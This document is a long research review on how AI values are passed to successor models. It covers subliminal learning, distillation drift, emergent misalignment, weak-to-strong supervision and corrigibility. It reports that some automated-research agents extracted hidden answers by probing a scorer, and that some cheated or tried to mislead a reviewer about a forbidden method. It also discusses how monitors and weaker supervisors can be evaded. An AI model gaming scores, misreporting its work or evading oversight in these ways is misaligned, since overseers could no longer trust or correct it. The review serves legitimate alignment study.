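In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal. In successful runs, the student names cats more often than before.

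Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average.

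A simplified version of the reasoning uses squared error as the measure of how far apart the outputs are. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. Training the student to close this gap changes its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and Δ is

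Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. A small step may leave the student where it was, but cannot take it further from the teacher. Nothing in the calculation depends on the subject of the data, which is why lists of numbers can carry a liking for cats. If the two models start from different weights, Δ no longer describes the difference between them, and the guarantee lapses.

Chauhan and Shah studied the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that nobody trained. The student trained only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's spare outputs, yet it classified 54 percent of real digits correctly, against 10 percent by chance. When the teacher learned in much larger steps, its weights moved far from the shared starting point and the student's accuracy fell to chance, although the teacher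 still recognised 95 percent of the digits.

Later studies disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model, trained with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 1 percent under a prompt identifying it as Qwen.

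In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they retrained every weight, and also between models that started from different weights. They compared each student with control students trained on an untreated model's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
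|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point is therefore unnecessary, but it makes a large difference when the student learns from number lists. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. Most of these models had 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability.

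Given these results, a successor with a new architecture would probably pick up fewer of its predecessor's hidden quirks from ordinary data, but developers also couldn't count on it to pick up the intended values without help. Nor could they determine what would carry over just by testing the predecessor. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at the beginning, and others on documents that stated it at the end. The two kinds of teacher were about equally biased, but the first kind passed on much less of the bias.

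### Ten generations of owls

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended the design to ten generations, making it one of the experiments that most closely resemble a line of successor models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to favour owls. Each copy generated 30,000 lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists that passed a filter. That student then generated the lists for the next student, and so on. Only the three initial teachers were trained on text about owls.

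All three teachers named an owl every time they had to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent by the tenth. The untreated model never named an owl in 300 answers. The first handover removed 44 percent of the behaviour, and each of the next nine removed, on average, about 10 percent of what was left. The 44 percent figure isn't a fair estimate of ordinary copying error, because the first handover also replaced text about owls with numbers.

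The team also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers'. By the tenth generation this shift was still about 58 percent of the teachers', and the losses were getting smaller. If the curve that fits the first ten generations continued, 45 percent would remain at generation 100. If each handover instead removed the average share lost between generations five and ten, about 15 percent would remain. Ten generations are too few to show whether the shift would slowly decay to zero or level off above it.

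The trait could also be present without appearing in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although the internal shift was still there. Adding that shift to the untreated model made it name owls in 19 percent of its answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that, after a single handover, students had picked up the teacher's internal shift even when the trait did not appear in their answers. A test of behaviour can therefore miss a trait that the model still carries. Intended values raise a different problem, because a successor might retain a value internally but fail to act on it in an unfamiliar setting.

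These figures probably overstate how well the process works. Vo and colleagues picked two of their three teachers because a large share of those teachers' lists passed the filter. Across eight teachers that all named owls every time, the share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. One line died out at the first step because its teacher mostly answered in words, which left its student with very little data.

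### Fading and growing traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tracked seven traits visible in the training text, including flattery, contempt for humanity and a tendency to give harmful advice. In their main experiments, each generation was again a fresh copy of the original model, trained on its predecessor's answers to questions about work, health and other personal matters. Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100.

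Most traits faded or stayed about the same. The amount of data mattered a lot. With 250 or 1,000 examples per generation, a trait called "bliss", a gushing mystical tone, held roughly steady, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 generations. Traits rarely grew. Of 270 runs that used free-form documents, only 12 showed a rise of 15 points or more, and such rises usually came with a loss of coherence. One model trained to be superstitious about luck ended up producing mostly emojis.

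In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) give a reason the amount of data matters. They created a teacher by adding a known vector to a model's internal activity, then tested how accurately a student could recover it. A student that saw the teacher's full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples. A student that saw only the numbers the teacher chose fell well short, even with tens of thousands. The small dataset contained enough information, but randomness in the teacher's choices obscured it. In their model, the typical size of this noise falls with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. Chemistry fixed the error rate for RNA copied without enzymes, but AI developers can reduce at least this source of error by using more examples or passing on full probabilities.

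Errors can grow from round to round when a model keeps training from where the last round ended. Roe and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give chosen answers and less likely to give rejected ones. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, and the models often remained coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. In the simple rule for accumulating errors, continued training can push b above 1, and restarting appears to keep it below 1.

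Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found a more worrying case, in which one model is both teacher and student. As the teacher it sees an extra remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and as the student it learns to give the same answer without the remark. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round. The training set was 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely.

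When the teacher wrote the training answers and the remark was "Excellent", Qwen3 14B's compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31 to 97 percent, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26 to 94 percent. When the student wrote the answers, compliance reached between 47 and 57 percent. Performance in mathematics and following instructions held up, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the change. Praise from a simulated user who accepted refusals also raised compliance, to as much as 64 percent.

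These results are worst cases in some respects. The team reported them from the stage of training with the highest combined misalignment scores, and the effect appeared with specially chosen harmless requests but not with randomly generated ones. Each round was a single small update, so the number of rounds is not comparable to Vo and colleagues' ten generations. But the experiment shows that safe answers and harmless feedback do not guarantee a safe successor.

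### Does safe behaviour survive distillation?

More ordinary kinds of distillation can weaken safety too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper, reports that distillation on harmless data eroded students' existing safety training across several model families. The main cause was a formatting choice unrelated to the teacher's values. Chat models normally receive text with standard markers that show who is speaking. Using these markers only for the teacher did little harm, but using them for the student consistently made it less safe.

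The teacher matters as well, though a bigger one is not always better. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on the safety reasoning of different teachers and found that the gap between teacher and student did not depend simply on the teacher's size or ability. Even the most capable student also lost 48 to 57 percent of its general usefulness after learning from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

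Commercial models give a longer but less controlled record. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found that attacks succeeded more often against the later GPT and Claude models, by 8 and 10 percent, and less often against the later Pixtral and Qwen models, by 7 and 5 percent. For GPT, attacks combining images and text became more successful, while text-only attacks became less so. These figures show that safety can fall from one release to the next, but they don't measure copying error rates, because the releases differ in their data, design and safety training, and their makers may have changed some behaviour on purpose.

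### Do values change together?

In Eigen's model, an error in one nucleotide doesn't affect the others, but research on emergent misalignment suggests that errors in values can spread. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to behave badly in ways unrelated to coding. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced this result and found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to filter out. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested. The largest open model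 had 397 billion parameters.

One explanation is that misbehaving in general is easier to learn than misbehaving on one task. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, models can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but the general solution is more stable and efficient. This fits the idea that a single direction in a model's activations controls good and bad conduct, since adjusting that direction is easier than adding an exception for code.

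Emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. The same paper cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially with the choice of judge or scoring threshold, and that the usual test doesn't separate bad values from a general loss of ability. Similarly, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on a teacher's numbers often made students more likely to express related traits as well, and that these spillovers formed clear clusters.

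The spread may also be avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Broad misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. In tests with medical data, stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67 percent of cases. This helps a developer who knows what to look for, but it doesn't always work.

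There is much less evidence that good conduct spreads than that bad conduct does. If it did spread, teaching a few values well could bring in many others. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained with a remark that told the model not to help with the request, compliance with unsafe requests fell or stayed about the same. This effect was far smaller than the rise that "Excellent" caused. They also mention earlier work in which self-distillation did little to improve alignment, and they leave open whether the method makes models worse more easily than it makes them better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model that already behaves fairly well has less room to improve. Still, these results don't justify relying on good conduct to spread by itself.

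Even weak links between errors would matter. If n details are equally likely to change, and every pair of changes has a correlation r, the total number of changes varies as much as it would with

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent blocks of equal size. With a million details and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 100 blocks. Both numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured r for human values. But if the correlation is anywhere near this size, Eigen's assumption of independent errors fails badly, and rare but very large losses become a real risk.

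One advantage of clustering is that a change affecting many values at once is easier to detect, since a test of common situations may reveal a problem that began somewhere obscure. But a value with few links to the others could disappear without changing any test score.

### Losing the rare cases

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models repeatedly trained on model outputs lose the unusual cases in the original data before they get worse at the common ones. They called this process model collapse.

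Sampling alone can produce this loss. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a teacher's answers expresses a particular value, and that each student trains on 10,000 answers, expresses the value exactly as often as it appeared in them, and then teaches the next student. On average the training set contains one such answer, but about 37 percent of the time it contains none, and the student cannot pass the value on. After ten generations, the value would be gone from about 84 percent of these chains of models. A value that began in one answer in 100 would almost certainly survive the same ten generations. These numbers are illustrative, and a real student may already have learned the value from earlier training on human writing, which would help preserve the value.

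As with an archived original, keeping the original data largely solves the problem in this example, because the value appears in every student's training data. Roe and colleagues cite later studies, including one by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that mixing real data with model outputs can prevent collapse. Those studies measured the outputs' general quality and variety, so they do not show that rare moral judgements survive. An example that appears once in a huge training set may also have very little influence on the student.

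Newer experiments suggest that decline over a few generations can be slow, but isn't always. In *Break Step* (2026), eight small models were trained repeatedly on their own text. When the random choices in each generation were independent, five models drifted slowly over three generations. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by amounts ranging from a third to about double. The other three lost coherence, which one measure of variety did not detect because the incoherent samples all differed from one another. Reusing the same random choices in every generation added a faster drift in particular phrases, which is another way that errors can fail to be independent.

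A student model can keep every option its teacher had and still use the rare ones less. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a smaller model trained on Claude's attempts to fix software. The student used all the same types of action, but its choices were less varied, with 0.41 bits less entropy. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in the values that successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models express, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. That narrowing could as easily come from deliberate training as from accidental loss.

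None of these experiments compares how well common and rare values survive the same handover, and the closest thing to an answer is theoretical. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simple model that sorts items into two classes, that training can transfer only the knowledge that the data expose. A student with limited capacity learns only the part of that knowledge it can represent. Even in subliminal learning, the liking for owls must have left some trace in the numbers.

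Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their students first recovered the parts of the teacher's vector that strongly affected its outputs. After 10,000 training steps, even students that saw the full probabilities had recovered 99 percent of the most influential part but only 77 percent of the least influential. When students see sampled numbers instead, noise most damages the least influential parts. If values behave like this vector, those that seldom affect a model's answers would have the highest error rates. A single u for all values would then be misleading, and developers would need to deliberately include rare cases in the training data.

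### How much information gets through?

A successor that still likes owls after ten handovers has preserved very little information, because picking one animal out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits. The experiment measured how well those bits survived, but the number lists could have carried far more. If each of the 30,000 lists had eight numbers below 1,000, the whole set could hold at most about 2.4 million bits.

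Even 2.4 million bits is only 0.3 percent of the low estimate for a usable description of human values. Nearly everything the students knew about people came with the original model, which the computer copied exactly. The experiments restore the model of culture, C, at every handover and test whether a small addition to it is transmitted. A developer who trains each successor from scratch would also have to ensure that C is transmitted.

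In an experiment with handwritten digits, Chauhan and Shah found that the teacher model's spare outputs carried about 1.84 of a possible 3.3 bits about which digit it was shown. When the teacher's weights moved too far from the starting point it shared with the student, the outputs still carried 1.79 bits, but the student could no longer use them. Counting the bits in the training data would therefore not be enough to tell whether values will be passed on, because a successor with a different internal organisation may be unable to use those bits.

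A better test would ask teacher and student to make thousands of value judgements, chosen so that nobody could predict the teacher's answers from the original model. Suppose the student agreed with the teacher on 90 percent of 10,000 independent yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally common and the disagreements falling at random. Each of the student's answers would then give about 0.53 bits of information about the teacher's answer, or about 5,300 bits in all. Finding enough independent questions would be hard, since values seem to change in clusters, and the total would be only a lower limit on the information passed between the two models.

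## Must an AI system hold rich values before it can preserve them?

In a line of AI systems, the counterpart of RNA's copying machinery is whatever checks that a successor still has the intended values. If that check requires a full grasp of human values, no line of systems could start with a rough grasp and improve it step by step. Reconstructed from the biology, the argument has three premises:

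1. Values survive in a redesigned successor only if somebody, or some system, judges whether the successor would act on them.
2. Judging this takes a standard about as rich as the values themselves.
3. The standard must have come through every earlier handover intact.

If all of this is true, only a system that already holds rich values can preserve them. Judging does seem necessary, and in unfamiliar situations it probably takes a fairly rich standard. But people can keep that standard outside the handovers.

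### Comparing files and judging conduct

Protecting a file against accidental damage takes very little information. A common method computes a 256-bit fingerprint from a file of any size. If the file changes by accident, the chance that its fingerprint stays the same is about one in 10⁷⁷. If the fingerprint has changed, an engineer can replace the damaged file with an intact copy without knowing what the file means.

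Biological copying enzymes also work without regard to what a gene does. They add a nucleotide if it pairs with the template, and the proofreading enzyme in coronaviruses removes nucleotides that pair badly. QT45, for example, could copy a hammerhead ribozyme although nothing in QT45 describes how to cut RNA. A copying enzyme therefore has to become more accurate as genomes grow, but it doesn't have to contain more information about them. Selection tests whether the genes work, so genomes don't have to carry instructions for that test.

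A fingerprint can't show whether a redesigned successor is an improvement or a disaster. Somebody has to examine what the successor does, including in situations nobody foresaw. Competition may favour bad values, so it can't replace that examination.

At least for now, a redesigned successor needs a judge, because in the distillation experiments traits faded, grew or spread when nobody corrected them. Judging would matter less if successors relearned the values accurately on their own.

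### How much does a judge need to know?

Developers can learn a lot about a successor's average conduct by checking it against a small standard. Suppose they draw 3,000 yes-or-no questions at random from the situations the successor will meet, agree on the right answers and keep them secret. The answer key is only 3,000 bits long. If the successor gets every question right, the developers can be 95 percent confident that it would err in fewer than about one situation in 1,000, however long a full description of the values would be.

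This method works poorly for rare cases. A value that matters in one situation out of 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of never coming up in the test. Showing that a successor errs less than once in a million situations would take about three million questions. The answer key is also useless in situations that its writers did not consider. It becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes may end up training it only to pass the test. A thin standard can catch common faults, but rare and new cases need a judge that can work out the answers for itself.

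Even that judge doesn't have to share the values. "Holding" values can mean containing information about them, being able to judge by them, or being motivated by them. A library contains information about human values but can't judge anything, and a language model that has only learned to predict human text is rather like a library. A scholar of canon law with no religious faith may judge expertly whether a new rule fits the Church's teaching, without caring whether anyone obeys it. A model trained to grade other models' answers is more like this scholar. A devout believer may care very much and still get the hard cases wrong. An assistant resembles the believer only if its values determine its own actions.

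Checking a successor takes good judgement and honest reporting, which is much less than a full set of human motives. A willingness to accept correction may be a similarly small starting point. Honesty is essential because a system with other aims might recognise a flawed successor and approve it anyway.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that most judges need to know less. A central source would work out what the institution's values imply. Other systems would check only whether each supervised system can predict the central source's verdicts and is motivated to follow them. Predictions are easy to check because the central source can supply the right answer. The motive is also simpler to test than agreement with a whole set of values, and a system that has it can ask for guidance when it is unsure, whereas a system that merely shares most of the values might go ahead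 on its own. Because this arrangement makes everything depend on the central source, Finnveden and colleagues would have several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acted on the result. Only the interpreters would need a rich standard, not the many systems that supervise everyday work.

### Keeping the standard outside the system

Written texts are the easiest standard to preserve, but like the library they can't judge anything, and each new system might interpret them differently.

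Human overseers can apply a standard as well as store it. They learned their values mainly from other people, so a bad handover between AI systems doesn't directly damage those values. But they lack time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that staff review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have reviewed it first. The volume of work pushes reviewers to approve it without proper scrutiny or hand the review to more agents. The paper warns of a "misalignment cycle" in which each generation of agents inherits its builders' faults and is more capable than they were. Human reviewers can't break that cycle if they see only the cases that faulty AI reviewers forward.

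The errors that reach human reviewers may be unusually hard to spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimising agents' work concentrates their mistakes among the kinds that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so a second agent's opinion could add little.

Using a preserved earlier model to judge its successor avoids the shortage of human time and combines the two kinds of check. Developers use a fingerprint to confirm that the old model hasn't changed, then use that model to judge the successor's conduct. Unlike early RNA's copying machinery, a good judge therefore has to arise only once, with people's help, and developers can then store it.

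An old judge may be much less capable than the system it has to assess. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a system can provably evade a supervisor from a strictly weaker class, because the supervisor can inspect only a limited part of its behaviour, and that a chain of stage-by-stage approvals never guarantees that safe behaviour will persist. Both claims concern methods that would have to work for every possible self-modifying program. Similarly, no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers can often prove that a particular program will. The argument rules out a universal guarantee, but a weaker judge's verdicts may still be useful, and experiments can measure how useful they are.

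### What can a weaker judge pass on?

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. If the small model scores 60 percent, and the larger model scores 75 percent when trained on the small model's labels and 90 percent when trained on correct answers, the larger model has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 90 percent.

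The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to train them varied by a factor of ten million.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the changes they tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, some about ethics | About half, with a GPT-4 student and a GPT-2-level supervisor | Nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student's confidence in its own answers |
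| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training through models of intermediate size helped |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever above 20% | Intermediate models did not help |

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from its original training, and the supervisor's labels mainly show it which part of that knowledge to use. But the worst results came from the task closest to human values. The students also learned some of their supervisors' errors, and when a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, which is encouraging because future systems will presumably be larger still.

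Burns and colleagues point out that the setting may be artificially easy, because the students had read text by people who could already do the tasks well. This is less of a flaw for ordinary human values, since successors will probably read the same kind of text, but it matters more for decisions that no human has faced. They also warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than these students imitated a small model's errors.

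*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of prior knowledge more clearly. The study used 471 versions of two models with about seven billion parameters each, saved at successive points in their original training. Each version learned from a supervisor with about one billion parameters to predict which answers people considered more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of 154 from one model, failed to beat their supervisor. Later versions beat it, but their performance then levelled off.

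Success was closely related to whether a simple test could read the relevant distinction from the student's internal activity. In one set of results, the test accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in performance. So a student apparently has to contain information about a value before a weak judge can draw it out. Because the researchers trained only a small layer on top of an otherwise fixed model, this is evidence about judging, not motivation.

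Their mathematical model also shows why progress might stop. The upper limit that they prove for the student's expected squared error falls during training towards

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

Here φ is an upper bound on the supervisor's bias, μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the right answer, δ is the size of the training steps, and G is an upper bound on their random variation. Smaller steps reduce the first term. The second term remains however long training continues, although halving the supervisor's bias cuts it to a quarter. The proof also requires the student to start fairly close to the right answer, which the original training makes possible. This requirement is a little like the one facing the first copying ribozyme, which had to reach a minimum accuracy before selection could improve it. The mathematical model treats the original training as a simple search for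 the main pattern in the data, so its numbers don't transfer to real systems.

Two other papers suggest caution about relying on a weak judge for long. According to *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), a student's performance approaches its supervisor's unless something constrains the training. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that a student inherits only some of a supervisor's errors, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. A preserved model might pass nearly every test of values and still be a poor choice of supervisor if its few errors were ones a successor readily learns.

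A weak judge may do better by commenting than by giving a verdict. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trained strong models with criticism from weaker ones, on the grounds that someone who can't solve a problem may still notice what is wrong with an attempt. The strong models improved on tests of reasoning and alignment as training went on. This is some of the more direct evidence that a useful standard can be less rich than the values it helps preserve, at least when the system being corrected can already act on criticism.

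The highest figure so far for weak-to-strong training needs careful reading. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

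The student learned without the correct answers, but the agents searching for a training method could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against those answers. Some agents extracted the answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. A rich standard outside both models therefore guided the search. The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their company's own training system, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's existing preferences properly.

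### Does a system use all its values when it builds a successor?

An AI system might hold rich values and still leave some of them out when it designs its successor. *Value drift threat models*, a forum post, describes an AI system with a thousand "shards", which are drives that activate more in some situations than in others. One of them might be concern for people. The post compares designing a successor to writing moral philosophy. People care about fun, but they often describe a rather bland ideal world when they have to justify every thought in a way others can follow. In ordinary life, a value left out of one decision can still influence the next, but designing a successor is a single large decision, so any value left out of it may be lost permanently.

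The post also suggests that a few shards may have most of the influence. Suppose there are 1,000 values and each one's influence is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth strongest has a tenth of the influence of the strongest. The top 100 would then have 69 percent of the total influence. A successor that kept only those 100 might seem normal in most situations while missing the other 900.

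According to the post, the drives that survive many handovers will probably be those useful to almost any system, such as seeking power and building tools. Concern for people lacks that advantage, and each successor may interpret it differently. A system might notice this drift and stop it, or mistake it for moral progress.

How much is lost depends partly on whether each system neglects the same values. If each handover drops a random tenth of the remaining values, about 35 percent of the original values survive ten handovers. If designing a successor always draws on the same nine-tenths of the values, the other tenth is lost at the first handover and nothing is lost after that. The post's argument doesn't show which is more likely.

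One reader objected that some huge decisions are easy, such as whether to destroy everything. The post's author replied that refusing is easy because it leaves other options open, whereas a permanent rule about what counts as human would be much harder to get right. A new successor is less permanent than such a rule if people can still retrain or withdraw it. Another commenter pointed out that a rapid change of environment can shift values without any successor, and that AI brings this risk to humans too. Human overseers are therefore not a perfectly fixed standard either.

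The post reports no experiments, but models' behaviour varies with the setting. For example, the tenth-generation students in the owl experiment stopped naming owls when the researchers removed the system prompt. Good behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave when training other models, and developers would need to test the model in that role.

### AI systems that correct other models

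Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already help develop their successors. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether these models can also improve another model's conduct. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers, which tried to correct ten kinds of misconduct in small open models.

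Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluation calculated the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. Agents could not use their own answers, or those of a stronger model, as training data. The evaluation rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

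| Misconduct | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Stating something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Treating demographic groups differently | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims a source does not support | 40% |
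| Hiding uncertainty | 39% |
| Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The best methods also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better in nearly all comparisons in Petri, an automated audit that places a model in adversarial conversations. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement did not generalise. This supports part of the premise about rich standards, since the correction was narrow when the standard was too narrow.

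For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

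In the experiment closest to a real handover, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65 percent of the safety gap on a Petri audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 examples. Their lengths varied, but at an assumed 1,000 characters each, they would total about 19 million bits, roughly 2 percent of the low estimate for a usable description of human values. The early version needed far less than a full description because it had already learned from human writing and had some alignment-relevant training.

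Sonnet didn't have to use its own values to do this, because its task was to raise a score and the audit contained the standard. The result weakens the claim that the system building a successor must itself hold rich values, but it doesn't show that the process could work without a rich standard somewhere.

A few agents' behavior also fit the concern about values changing with the task. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from cheating. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more determined to get a high score might try harder.

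High scores can mislead even without cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact, found that the measures often matched the real aim poorly and that models misunderstood the spirit of the task. Each run also produced a couple of hundred sets of dense technical changes, and researchers who looked through the records often formed mistaken impressions.

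Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect some faults to have no benchmark, because the faults are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. One remedy they propose is to train a model on the faults of past generations of models to predict those of the next, so that people can build tests before the faults appear. Such a model would need much more than a list of correct answers, because it would have to recognise which unfamiliar kinds of conduct count as faults.

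## Can a willingness to be corrected stand in for rich values?

People already hold rich values, so an AI system may not need its own copy of them if it lets people correct its mistakes and builds successors that do the same. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for a system (its overseers). It would break the regress in which only a system with rich values can preserve them, because the overseers would supply the standard for judging mistakes. Corrigibility also seems much shorter to describe than human values. But it preserves values only as well as the overseers can spot faults, and nobody has shown that a slightly faulty version of it would repair itself.

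### Why a corrigible system might build better successors

In *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano (2017) uses the term broadly. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right system, correct any mistakes, stay informed, keep control of his resources, and make sure later systems do all this too.

His argument concerns how a system would choose the design of its successor. Most agents would choose a successor that shares their own preferences, so a system with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would pass on the distortion, perhaps with new errors. A corrigible system would instead choose a successor that shares the overseer's preferences. It can do this without knowing exactly what they are, because it knows that the overseer would want its approximation of them to improve. Many imperfect starting points would therefore lead to the same place. Such a range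 of starting points is called a basin of attraction, because water anywhere in a basin drains to the lowest point.

Christiano contrasts walking on a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, with walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the sides turn a walker back. If corrigible systems are like the walker in the ravine, developers can worry about the rare events that would throw a system out, and much less about small errors.

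In Christiano's proposal, an agent is willing to be corrected because it is "act-based", meaning that it considers what its overseer would want it to do now. It might predict how happy the overseer would be with each possible action. If the overseer presses the off switch, the agent turns off because it predicts that the overseer wants it to. That prediction takes very little knowledge of human values. Christiano also thinks that any system clever enough to devise a deception could easily predict that its overseer would object.

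He doesn't expect the same resilience from a system that accepts correction only because doing so serves the long-term values it shares with people. If its values differed even slightly from theirs, it would have a reason to resist correction, and its corrigibility could fail completely.

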